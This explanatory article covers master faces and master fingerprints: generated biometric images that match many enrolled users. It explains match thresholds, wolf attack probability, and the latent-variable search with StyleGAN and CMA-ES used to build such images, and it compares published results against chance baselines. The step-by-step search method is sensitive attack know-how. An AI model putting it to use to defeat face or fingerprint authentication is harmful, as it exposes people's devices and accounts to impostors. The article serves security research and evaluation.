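# Master faces: how a few generated face images can match many people in face recognition systems

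## How a system decides that two photos show the same person

A master face is a face image, usually made by a generator network, that a face recognition system accepts as a match for many different people. An attacker can try it on a phone, a bank login or a door without knowing whose face the system has on file. The idea drew wide attention when Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) reported in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* that fewer than ten generated faces matched over 40 percent of the people in a well-known test collection. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of a threat master faces pose to newer systems. To judge a figure like this, readers need to know how a system decides that two photos match and how often it errs without a skilled attack.

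### From photo to embedding

A face recognition system does not compare photographs directly. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

Before a system can compare two faces, a detector has to find the face in each photo and draw a box around it. A second routine then locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts, turns and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, which describes a training method still in wide use, use five facial points and cut out a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. This alignment step matters a good deal. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite FaceNet, a recognition model from 2015, whose accuracy rose from 98.87 to 99.63 percent with alignment, a reduction of about two thirds in its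 errors.

The recognition model, a neural network, converts the aligned crop into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the face. Older models often use 128 numbers, while the four specialised face models tested in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) all use 512. In the typical system described in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026), a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values becomes a crop of 12,544 pixels, then 512 numbers, and finally a single similarity score. When a person enrols, the system computes an embedding and stores it, and papers often call this stored copy a template.

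The network learns which differences between faces to keep and which to ignore from a training collection with many photos of each of many thousands of people. In the ArcFace method every embedding has the same length, so only its direction counts, and all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. Each person in the training collection has a centre on that sphere. For a photo of person $y$, training tries to make this quantity small:

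$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the centre of the right person, and the $\theta_j$ are the angles to everyone else's centres. Deng and colleagues set the scale $s$ to 64 and the margin $m$ to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The margin makes the formula treat the photo as if it were 29 degrees further from its own centre than it is, so the network can do well only by leaving a clear gap between one person and the next. During training, the angle between a photo and its own centre falls from around 90 degrees to around 30.

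Nearly everyone who enrols in a system is absent from the collection of faces used to train its network. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that nothing guarantees the learned mapping will work well on new faces. It may place two new people's faces closer together than it should.

An embedding also means nothing outside the model that produced it. Rubab and colleagues took embeddings of news photographs from one model and looked for the nearest embeddings from another. The right person came first about 0.2 percent of the time. They then fitted a single rotation of the whole space, using 70 percent of the people, and tried it on the other 30 percent. The right person now came first 99.6 percent of the time. So these two models arrange people in much the same way relative to one another, and mostly differ in where they put the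 axes. (That is a result about real photographs. It does not follow that an image built to exploit one model's mistakes will exploit another's.)

### The match threshold and its two errors

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead. For embeddings of length 1, $\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,y)$, so any cut-off on one scale can be converted to an equivalent cut-off on the other.

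The system declares a match when the similarity reaches the match threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so whoever chooses it has to trade one kind of mistake against the other.

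In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) measured the trade-off between false matches and missed genuine matches. They compared photos of different people from a large training collection and, for each target false match rate, chose the threshold at which that share of pairs matched by mistake. They then measured how many genuine pairs each threshold accepted in two other collections: LFW, a set of news photographs, and AgeDB-30, where the two photos of a person may have been taken many years apart. The results for one model trained with the ArcFace method are as follows.

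| Target false match rate | Cosine threshold | As an angle | Genuine pairs refused, LFW | Genuine pairs refused, AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.185 | 79.3° | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.241 | 76.1° | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.301 | 72.5° | 0.5% | 9.2% |

Cutting false matches a hundredfold makes the system refuse almost no additional genuine pairs on the news photographs, but on the photos with age gaps it means refusing roughly one genuine pair in eleven. At the loosest setting, two embeddings can be 79 degrees apart and still count as the same person. Such a wide angle can still indicate a match because two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart.

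The false match rate a system is normally set to allow depends on its use. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a recommendation from Frontex, the European border agency, of 1 in 1,000 or stricter. The US standards institute NIST, which runs a continuing public test of face recognition algorithms, uses 1 in a million by default for one-to-one comparison. At that setting, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm a little above the middle of a field of more than 350 failed to match about 1.1 percent of pairs of border photographs showing the same person.

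A raw threshold from one product can't be used in another, because developers score on different scales. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some use 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and none of these scores is a probability that two faces match. Amazon's face comparison service scores from 0 to 100, and Paik and Hwang found that a score of 68.7 corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which is very different from a 68.7 percent chance of a match.

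So the sensible way to compare attacks on different systems is at equal false match rates, though even this has a catch. NIST asks for test pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, because those are the people a system is likeliest to confuse. Paik and Hwang, like many academic groups, pair everyone in a collection with everyone else. Most such pairs look nothing alike, so a nominal 1 in 1,000 measured that way permits a looser threshold than the same figure measured NIST's way. (Many papers also write "false acceptance rate" for the false match rate. The international standard reserves that term for whole transactions, which may include several tries.)

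Everything so far describes verification (1:1), where the system checks a face against one claimed identity, as a phone does before unlocking. In identification (1:N), the system searches for a face among everyone on a list, as some building entrances and aircraft boarding gates do. The corresponding error rate is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not on the list that return a match. It grows with the length of the list because each added person is another chance for a false match.

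### The zero-effort impostor

The weakest attacker worth considering is the zero-effort impostor, who presents an ordinary face and hopes for a false match. By definition, one try succeeds with a probability equal to the false match rate $f$. Most systems permit a few tries before they lock, and this attempt budget can be spent on different faces. If the tries are independent, each fails with probability $1-f$, all $Q$ of them fail with probability $(1-f)^Q$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

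$$P = 1-(1-f)^Q \approx Qf.$$

Multiplying the number of tries $Q$ by the false match rate $f$ slightly overestimates the chance of at least one false match, but the estimate is very close as long as $Qf$ is small. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, nine tries have a 0.896 percent chance of producing a false match, and multiplication gives 0.9 percent. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.009 percent. Each try has to use a different face, because presenting one photo nine times mostly repeats the first result.

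Paik and Hwang tested this baseline by drawing random faces from a public collection and counting how many people in LFW matched at least one of them. With the threshold on a model called ElasticFace set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, five faces matched 0.522 percent of people, ten matched 1.041 percent and thirty matched 3.090 percent. These figures fit the formula almost exactly if the true rate on LFW is 1.05 in 1,000. The small difference is unsurprising because the threshold came from a different collection. The relative difference is larger at the strictest setting, where ten faces matched 0.017 percent of people instead of the 0.01 percent expected from multiplication, but both numbers are tiny.

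An attack with master faces has to match more people than the same number of photos of strangers would. Researchers usually report the coverage of a set of images, which is the share of people in a test collection whom at least one image matches. If the attacker can try every image once, coverage is the chance of getting in as a victim picked at random from that collection. A set of nine master faces with 0.9 percent coverage at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the attacker no advantage, because nine photos of strangers would match about as many people.

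### One victim, a few victims, anyone

Much of the research on fooling face recognition concerns adversarial examples, which Kilany and Mahfouz define as images deliberately altered to mislead a neural network in ways a human observer does not notice. An attacker can use one to avoid recognition or to impersonate someone else. To impersonate someone, the attacker normally picks a victim, obtains a photo of that person, and alters an image until its embedding is close enough to the victim's. The altered image can then open the victim's account, but it would open another person's only by chance.

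A morph blends the faces of two or more known people into one picture that should match all of them. It can also fool a human viewer. Nguyen and colleagues describe its use against automated border control, where one traveller uses another's identity. The attacker still needs a photo of each person the morph is meant to match.

A master face is universal, meaning that it is made to match as many people as possible rather than a particular person. In the terms of *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023), it is the extreme case of impersonating several identities at once. It need not be an adversarial example in the strict sense, because a generator can produce the whole face from scratch. There may be no original image or hidden alteration, only an ordinary-looking face whose embedding is close to those of many people. Some researchers instead alter a real photograph to match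 many people, and the result can be both a master face and an adversarial example.

The attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as the goal. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the recognition model and can compute embeddings without limit and calculate which change to the image will raise the similarity fastest. Similarity scores alone are still a strong guide, because the attacker can check after each small change whether the image has moved closer to the victim. A bare accept or reject decision is much less informative, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same result. Papers call both of these last two cases "black-box", despite the large difference between them. Nguyen and colleagues instead call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the architecture and the training data of the target model, grey-box if the attacker knows only one of these, and black-box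 if the attacker knows neither.

The weakest attacker is a stranger at a login screen, who gets a handful of tries, learns only whether each was accepted or rejected, and has no knowledge of the model and no photo of the victim. Paik and Hwang argue that these limits rule out most published attacks, which is why engineers commonly treat the zero-effort baseline as the practical measure of a system's security. Master faces might beat that baseline under the same limits. The attacker makes the images beforehand, with a different recognition model and a public collection of faces, and then uses the few real tries on them. Whether this succeeds depends on transfer, meaning whether an image made with one model also fools another.

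### The test collections

This research repeatedly uses four collections of face photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, holds 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, taken from news articles. In the portion that Nguyen and colleagues used, fewer than a quarter of the faces are female. CASIA-WebFace, from 2014, holds 494,414 photos of 10,575 people, gathered from the web. Researchers mainly use it to train recognition models, though Paik and Hwang use it for testing. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), from 2019, was made to compare accuracy across racial groups. MOBIO, from 2012, comes from research on biometrics for mobile devices and has 30,326 images, with more varied poses and lighting than LFW.

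MOBIO has far fewer people than its image count suggests. Terhörst and colleagues note that earlier work on master faces tested on a subset of it with 58 identities. Matching one of them by chance adds 1.7 percentage points to an attack's coverage, about a hundred times what one match would add on the whole of LFW.

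## Natural impostors and master fingerprints, 1998 to 2018

The calculation for the zero-effort impostor assumed that every stranger has the same chance of a false match. Researchers in speaker recognition had long suspected that the chance varies from person to person, because a few voices seemed to cause most of the errors. That suspicion led to work on fingerprints, and then to work on master faces.

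### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, tested whether the unevenness was real, using recordings from a NIST evaluation of systems that check a voice against a claimed speaker. They sorted speakers into four types:

- Sheep are the ordinary majority, for whom the systems work well.
- Goats are hard to recognise, and cause more than their share of missed genuine matches.
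- Lambs are easy to imitate: a randomly chosen stranger is unusually likely to pass as a lamb.
- Wolves are good at imitating, in that their own speech is unusually likely to pass as someone else's.

Lambs and wolves both add false matches, the lamb as the person on file and the wolf as the person at the microphone.

Each comparison scores a recording by speaker $j$ against the stored voice model of speaker $k$. The distribution of scores between different people should not depend on $j$ if there are no wolves, or on $k$ if there are no lambs. If there are no goats, the scores people get against their own models should not depend on who they are. To get enough data, one laboratory used its system to compare every test recording with every model, giving 399,462 comparisons between different speakers. All the speakers were women recorded on the same type of microphone, so neither sex nor microphone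 type could explain the differences between them.

To find wolves, Doddington and colleagues took each recording's highest score against anyone else's model and averaged these maxima for each speaker. If speakers did not differ, about one in twenty would fall outside a 95 percent band. The researchers counted speakers above the band as wolves. Tests rejected all three "no difference" hypotheses at the 1 percent level. Goats hurt performance most. At one setting, the most goat-like quarter of speakers caused three quarters of the missed matches. The researchers expected a continuum rather than separate classes, and acknowledged that some of the effect might come from factors such as the phone a person usually uses.

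Other researchers applied the scheme to faces and added more animals. In *How Unique Is a Face* (2021), a "chameleon" is someone both easy to recognise and easy to imitate. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012) questioned the usefulness of these categories in *The Biometric Menagerie*. They ran twelve tests on one collection of iris images and concluded that who counts as a wolf depends on how the system encodes the iris and where it sets the threshold, as well as on the person. They also pointed out that if A's similarity to B equals B's similarity to A, nobody can say which is the wolf and which the lamb. Cosine similarity is symmetric in this way, so the two types coincide among people enrolled in a face recognition system. (In the voice data, where a recording was compared with a stored model, the wolf and lamb rankings correlated only weakly, at about 0.26.) A master face avoids this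 ambiguity because it belongs to nobody on file. It still depends on the system's settings, since a face can be a wolf for one recognition model at one threshold and harmless with a different model or threshold.

Uneven resemblance also makes the false match rate harder to measure. A test with 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them, so one wolf can affect many results. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studied this with general image models on products, birds, cars and landmarks, but not faces. Thresholds set in the usual way, from all pairs pooled, gave false match rates up to 2.87 times the intended rate.

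### The strongest possible wolf

Doddington and colleagues looked for wolves among real speakers. An attacker has a wider choice. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed measuring a system by the best single input that anyone could present to it, natural or artificial:

$$\mathrm{WAP}=\max_{s\in S_A}\ \underset{t\in T_h}{\mathrm{avg}}\ \Pr[\,s \text{ matches } t\,]$$

Here $T_h$ is the set of stored templates of all people and $S_A$ is the set of all possible inputs, including artificial ones. The false match rate has the same form but averages over real people instead of taking the maximum, so it can never exceed the wolf attack probability (WAP). The attacker in this definition knows the matching algorithm completely but nothing about the victim's face, finger or voice.

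Suppose that among 1,000 people, one person falsely matches 200 others and no other pair matches. The false match rate is only 0.04 percent (200 out of 499,500 pairs), yet that person would be accepted as a randomly chosen other user 20 percent of the time. If the wolf is artificial, the false match rate may not reflect it at all, because the rate is averaged only over real people.

Une and colleagues worked through a case with fingerprints. Many fingerprint systems compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. In the simplified model they took over from earlier work, a minutia can sit at any of 400 positions and point in any of four directions. A stored print has 40 minutiae, and 25 of them must agree in both position and direction. A forged print with 40 random minutiae passes with a probability of about $2^{-111}$. Now put a minutia at all 400 positions. Every stored position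 is then hit automatically, and only the directions remain to chance:

$$\sum_{t=25}^{40}\binom{40}{t}\left(\tfrac14\right)^t\left(\tfrac34\right)^{40-t}\approx 2^{-21}$$

That probability is about one in two million, which is still small but $2^{90}$ times larger than before. If the system requires only ten agreeing minutiae, it accepts the overfilled print more than half the time. The earlier work had dismissed such prints as easy to spot and reject. That is a fair point about a complete product, but Une and colleagues first wanted to know how strong the matching rule was by itself.

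In their second, more extreme case, a published finger-vein algorithm labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted a mismatch only where one image had vein and the other had background. An image made entirely of ambiguous pixels therefore produces no mismatches, so it matches every person at every threshold. Une and colleagues call such an image a universal wolf. They had not found one for the whole system, which includes the step that extracts the vein pattern from a photograph of the finger.

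They also proved that if no input matches more than a share WAP of the population, matching everyone takes at least 1/WAP inputs, which is 20 when the WAP is 5 percent. Nobody can test every possible image on a neural network, so a search for wolves can only show that the WAP is at least the share matched by the best wolf found.

### One print, many stored patches

A phone's fingerprint sensor is usually smaller than a fingertip and captures a slightly different patch at each touch. To avoid locking out its owner, the phone stores several partial prints at enrolment, often from more than one finger, and accepts a touch that matches any of them. *MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2017) examined how this affects security.

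In NYU Tandon's account of the work, *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, Memon says about 4 percent of users choose the PIN 1234. The team based their threshold on that figure, defining a MasterPrint as a print that matches at least 4 percent of the others in a random batch. Using commercial matching software, they found an average of 92 MasterPrints in every 800 partial prints, but only one among 800 full prints.

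They obtained MasterPrints in two ways, which Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, describe. The first was to compare every print in a collection with all the others and keep the most successful. The second started from those winners and altered their minutiae step by step, keeping changes that matched more people. The measure of success for a print $M$ was the share of users with at least one matching stored print:

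$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1-\prod_{t}\bigl(1-\varphi(M,F^i_t)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $F^i_t$ is the $t$-th stored print of user $i$, and $\varphi$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A single match makes the product zero, and the user then counts as broken into. According to the paper's conclusions, which Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) reproduced, one MasterPrint matched 1.4 percent of the partial prints but 10.6 percent of the users at a false match rate of 0.1 percent. Each user had twelve partial prints on file.

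With five tries and the same false match rate, a set of five MasterPrints matched 26.46 percent of users in a collection with twelve stored prints per finger. In another collection, with about 80 per finger, it matched 65.20 percent. These figures need the right baseline. Five ordinary prints against twelve stored ones make 60 comparisons, and against 80 they make 400. If every comparison erred independently at the nominal 0.1 percent, strangers' prints would already succeed about 6 percent and 33 percent of the time. So the famous 65 percent is perhaps twice what chance gives, and much of the weakness lies in storing 80 patches. The less quoted 26 percent is the stronger evidence for MasterPrints as such. (Patches of one finger overlap, so the true baselines are probably somewhat lower.)

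All of this was simulated, and none of it was tried on an actual phone. Memon also noted that a given manufacturer might not use minutiae.

Better search methods soon raised the share of users that a MasterPrint could match. In the 2018 paper, Roy and colleagues split each collection in half by finger, built MasterPrints on one half and tested them on the other. At a false match rate of 0.01 percent, with twelve stored prints and five tries, the step-by-step method matched 4.72 percent of users and the best new method matched 17.50 percent, compared with about 0.6 percent expected by chance. Building on the same analysis, Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) proposed in *MasterPrint Attack Resistance* that a phone keep only those partial prints that represent the finger well and score low against a bank of known MasterPrints.

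### DeepMasterPrints: from minutiae to pictures

The synthetic MasterPrints were lists of minutiae, which cannot be pressed onto a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) made complete images in *DeepMasterPrints*. They trained a generator on real fingerprints to turn any list of 100 numbers into a plausible print, then searched over those numbers for prints that matched as many people as possible. The search, called latent variable evolution, needs only the matcher's results. It took three days per print.

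Random prints from the generator had about twice the false match rate of real ones, which suggests that the generator tended to produce common patterns. Prints found by search matched far more often. Bontrager and colleagues tested them on 360 fingers not used in the search, each with twelve stored partial prints. In the table below, the chance column assumes twelve independent comparisons at the nominal false match rate, and the other columns come from their paper.

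| False match rate per comparison | One ordinary print, by chance | One earlier MasterPrint | One DeepMasterPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.88% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.60% | 22.50% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 33.40% | 76.67% |

At the middle setting, which Bontrager and colleagues consider realistic, a single image matched more than a fifth of the accounts, around nineteen times the chance rate. At the strictest setting it matched four fingers out of 360 (1.1 percent), fewer than the older method did, though the counts are too small for the difference to mean much. The same print had matched 6.94 percent of the fingers used in the search, so most of its success there did not carry over to new people.

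Master prints worked less well on other matching software. Bontrager and colleagues tested the print made for the strictest setting on two matchers that the search had never used. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, it matched 2.78 and 3.61 percent of users. They describe the first result as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, which is consistent with comparing it to the 0.1 percent rate for a single stored print. But an ordinary fingerprint tested against twelve stored prints per user would match about 1.2 percent of users, so the advantage is only two or three times. A second print, from a generator trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.06 percent of users on one of these matchers and 0.83 percent on the other.

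### Why whole faces looked safer

The fingerprint results depended heavily on capturing only part of the finger, whereas a face camera normally captures the whole face. MasterPrints had been common among partial prints and almost absent among full ones. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020), which applied the idea to faces, drew the same contrast between small, low-resolution sensors and full-face input. A partial sample was not strictly necessary, since Doddington's wolves had appeared in thirty-second recordings, but those wolves were somewhat better than average at passing for others, far from able to open a fifth of all accounts.

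The number of stored templates also affected the chance of a match. The phones in these studies gave each attempt 12 or 80 chances to match, while a system that keeps one embedding per person gives each image only one.

A minutiae matcher compares fingerprints by counting agreeing points under a fixed rule, while face recognition methods such as ArcFace train a network to separate different people's faces in an embedding space. Terhörst and colleagues later objected that the case for master faces assumes many people crowd together in some part of that space, which this training is meant to prevent.

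In some settings, a generated face must also look real to people. Some of the best DeepMasterPrints came from inputs more than three standard deviations outside the range on which the generator had trained. These images looked distorted, but the matcher still accepted them as fingerprints. Few people would notice anything odd about a smudged ridge, but they are much quicker to notice a malformed face.

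## The first generated master faces, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Nguyen and colleagues, based mainly at Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, applied the master-print search to faces. They kept the search method of DeepMasterPrints but replaced the fingerprint generator with StyleGAN, a network that produces realistic portraits. One of the resulting faces matched about a third of the people in a test set from LFW, though at a loose threshold, and it failed on two of the three other recognition models they tried. In a larger study, posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022, the group examined when such faces also work on other models, and whether they still work after someone prints them and photographs the print.

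### Latent variable evolution, step by step

StyleGAN turns a latent vector of 512 numbers into a face image. Almost any vector of ordinary random values gives a plausible face, and a small change to the vector usually changes the face only slightly. A search can therefore try out vectors instead of pixels, and nearly everything it tries will look like a person. The 2020 version runs as follows:

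1. Draw 22 latent vectors at random.
2. Generate a face from each vector.
3. Compute each face's embedding with a recognition model and compare it with the embeddings of a collection of real people, who stand in for the unknown users of the target system.
4. Score each face by its average similarity to all of them, and store the best face of the round.
5. Use the scores to shift the region from which the next 22 vectors come, and go back to step 2.

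After 1,000 rounds, the best of the 1,000 stored faces is the master face. By then the search has generated 22,000 faces and used the attacker's own copy of a recognition model to compare each with everyone in the collection. Each search took less than 24 hours on an ordinary PC without a graphics processor.

The scoring differs from the fingerprint work. Bontrager and colleagues had scored each print by the number of people it matched. If none of the candidates matches anyone, they all score zero and the search has nothing to go on. Nguyen and colleagues used the average similarity instead:

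$$s(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(G(z),E_j\bigr)$$

Here $G(z)$ is the face generated from latent vector $z$, $E_j$ is the photo of the $j$-th of $N$ people, and sim is the similarity the recognition model computes between them. This score changes smoothly, so the search can rank candidates even when none of them matches anyone.

It also changes what the search optimizes. Suppose the similarity is cosine similarity and all embeddings have length 1. For a candidate with embedding $x$ and people with embeddings $t_j$, the average of the products $x\cdot t_j$ is $x\cdot\bar t$, where $\bar t$ is the average of all the $t_j$. The highest possible score therefore goes to a face whose embedding points in the same direction as $\bar t$. Such a face is moderately similar to many people, but another face might exceed the match threshold for more people.

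### How CMA-ES picks the next candidates

Step 5 uses an optimiser called CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes it as sampling from a bell-shaped cloud of points that moves, grows or shrinks, and changes shape from round to round:

$$z_k = m+\sigma y_k,\qquad y_k\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$$

The vector $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ sets its overall size, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape. At the start $C$ is the identity matrix, which makes the cloud round.

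After scoring, CMA-ES ranks the candidates and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, z_{(i)}$$

Here $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th best candidate, $\mu$ is half the number of candidates, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With 22 candidates and Hansen's default weights, the best one has a weight of 26 percent and the eleventh about half a percent. A candidate's weight depends only on its rank, so it makes no difference how far the best candidate is ahead of the others.

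The shape changes more slowly. In its basic form the update is

$$C \leftarrow (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,pp^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,y_{(i)}y_{(i)}^{\mathsf T}$$

where $y_{(i)}$ is the step from the old centre to the $i$-th best candidate, divided by $\sigma$, and $p$ is a running total of the centre's recent movements, with older ones fading out. Adding $yy^{\mathsf T}$ stretches the cloud along $y$, which makes similar steps likelier in the next round. The size $\sigma$ also depends on the recent movements. If they keep pointing the same way, the steps are too short and $\sigma$ grows. If they cancel each other out, it shrinks.

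For a toy example, let the latent vectors have two numbers instead of 512, let three people (A, B and C) be in the collection, and set the match threshold at 0.40. The cloud starts at (0, 0) and gives four candidates:

| Candidate | Latent vector | Similarity to A | to B | to C | Average | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
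| 3 | (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.2, −1.2) | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |

All four candidates would tie at zero if they were ranked by number of matches. Candidates 1 and 2 have the highest average similarities, and Hansen's default weights for four candidates are about 0.8 and 0.2. The new centre is 0.8 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.6, 1.0) = (0.92, 0.36). The next round might include (1.3, 0.4), which has similarities of 0.45, 0.38 and 0.47 and so matches A and C.

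Ranking faces by average similarity can also favor a face that matches fewer people. A face with a similarity of 0.39 to all three people matches nobody, yet it ranks above a face with similarities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10, which matches A but averages only 0.30. This may be sensible early in a search, since a small increase in similarity would make the first face match everyone. At the end of a search, it could reduce the number of matches.

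With 512 numbers per vector, $C$ has 131,328 independent entries. The 22 candidates per round are Hansen's default for 512 dimensions. His default settings also make $C$ change so slowly that 1,000 rounds replace only about 4 percent of the original matrix. The term with $p$ can stretch the cloud much faster along a direction in which the centre keeps moving, but 1,000 rounds are far too few to learn the cloud's full shape. Most of the progress in these searches probably came from moving the centre and adjusting the cloud's size.

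Most neural network methods calculate a gradient, which shows which change to the vector raises the score fastest, but CMA-ES does not. Bontrager and colleagues avoided gradients in their fingerprint work because their commercial matcher reported how well prints matched but not which pixels mattered, and because a count of matches changes in jumps and so has no useful slope. In the face experiments, Nguyen and colleagues had the recognition models themselves and a smooth score, so they could have computed gradients through both the recognition model and the generator. Still, a search without gradients also works on software that returns only similarity scores. Hansen recommends CMA-ES for rugged problems with many local peaks, though he notes that it can still get stuck on one.

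### What the 2020 faces matched

Nguyen and colleagues used only models and data that anyone could download. StyleGAN had learned from 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. They tried four recognition models:

- Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on CASIA-WebFace, which they used for the searches.
- The same architecture trained on MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10.5 million photos and some 21 times the size of CASIA-WebFace.
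- An open version of FaceNet, also trained on MS-Celeb.
- DR-GAN, trained on CASIA-WebFace and a second collection called Multi-PIE.

One search used photos from LFW and another used photos from MOBIO. Each master face was then tested on people whose photos had not been used in the search.

The face from the LFW search matched 30 to 35 percent of new people in LFW on the model used to make it, close to the rate of about 35 percent reached during the search. The face also worked on DR-GAN, which was trained partly on the same photos as the search model. It failed on both models trained on MS-Celeb, and it failed with every model on MOBIO.

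The MOBIO search reached a match rate of about 30 percent. On the search model, its face then matched 12 to 20 percent of new people in MOBIO and 7 to 12 percent in LFW, but it failed on the other three models. Neither face worked against any model trained on different photos from the search model, so an attacker who didn't know how the target was trained had little reason to expect success.

The significance of a 35 percent match rate depends partly on how the match threshold was set. Nguyen and colleagues set each model's threshold at the equal error rate, the point where the false match rate and the false non-match rate are the same. McCool, Marcel and colleagues, who built MOBIO, set thresholds the same way in *Bi-Modal Person Recognition on a Mobile Phone* (2012), choosing the threshold on a development group and applying it to a separate evaluation group. This is a reasonable way to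 compare the accuracy of different models, but it's an odd security setting because the worse a model is at telling people apart, the looser its threshold becomes.

According to the follow-up, the search model accepted ordinary impostors on LFW 2.3 percent of the time in the development group and 3.3 percent in the evaluation group. Frontex recommends a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is more than twenty times stricter. At 3.3 percent, about thirteen photos of strangers would match as many people as one master face that matches 34.7 percent. The master face was therefore about ten times as effective per try as an ordinary photo, but in a system that was already easy to get into. Neither paper reports how many people the faces would match at a stricter threshold.

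The MOBIO figures also rest on very few people. McCool and colleagues recorded 150 participants and divided them into 50 for training, 42 for development and 58 for evaluation. A match rate of 12 to 20 percent therefore means that a face matched at most a dozen people in either test group. Even a face that matches none of 58 people could have a true match rate as high as 5 percent.

### Searching with two models at once

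An obvious way to improve transfer is to search for a face that fools two recognition models instead of one. In the follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues ran five searches that each used one model and one database, and three that each combined two of those model-database pairs. The combined searches scored each candidate face with both models and averaged the two scores. The researchers then tested all eight resulting faces on the four earlier models and on an ArcFace model trained on MS-Celeb.

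The table shows the percentage of people in the LFW evaluation group matched by faces from four searches that used LFW photos. "Inception" stands for Inception-ResNet-v2.

| Target model | Ordinary impostor | Search with Inception (CASIA) | Search with DR-GAN | Search with both | Search with Inception (MS-Celeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (CASIA) | 3.3 | 34.7 | 19.7 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
| DR-GAN | 3.7 | 8.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 0.8 |
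| Inception (MS-Celeb) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| FaceNet (MS-Celeb) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| ArcFace (MS-Celeb) | 12.3 | 13.6 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 2.5 |

Combining Inception (CASIA) with DR-GAN worked well. The resulting face matched more than a quarter of people on both models, though its match rate on each was about five percentage points lower than that of the face made for that model alone.

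Inception (MS-Celeb), in the last column, is much harder to fool, and the best face for it matched only 8.1 percent. But that was 27 times the 0.3 percent that an ordinary impostor matched, a larger advantage than the 34.7 percent face had on its own model. The same master face did worse than an ordinary impostor against the two models trained on CASIA-WebFace.

In the ArcFace row, a face made with DR-GAN matched 26.3 percent of people on a more modern model that the search had never used. This model's results are weak evidence about a properly working ArcFace system, because its equal error rate on the development group was around 14 percent. ArcFace models normally make very few errors on LFW, even at much stricter thresholds, which suggests that something in the set-up did not suit this one, perhaps the way the software cropped the photos.

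The other two combined searches used LFW photos with one model and MOBIO photos with the other, and both had problems. One paired Inception (CASIA) on LFW with Inception (MS-Celeb) on MOBIO. During the search, the match rate rose on one model and stayed near zero on the other. The finished face matched 27.3 percent of the LFW evaluation group on Inception (CASIA). On Inception (MS-Celeb), it matched only 0.9 percent of people in IJB-A, a third test collection. The face from the MOBIO search with that model alone had matched 20.5 percent of them.

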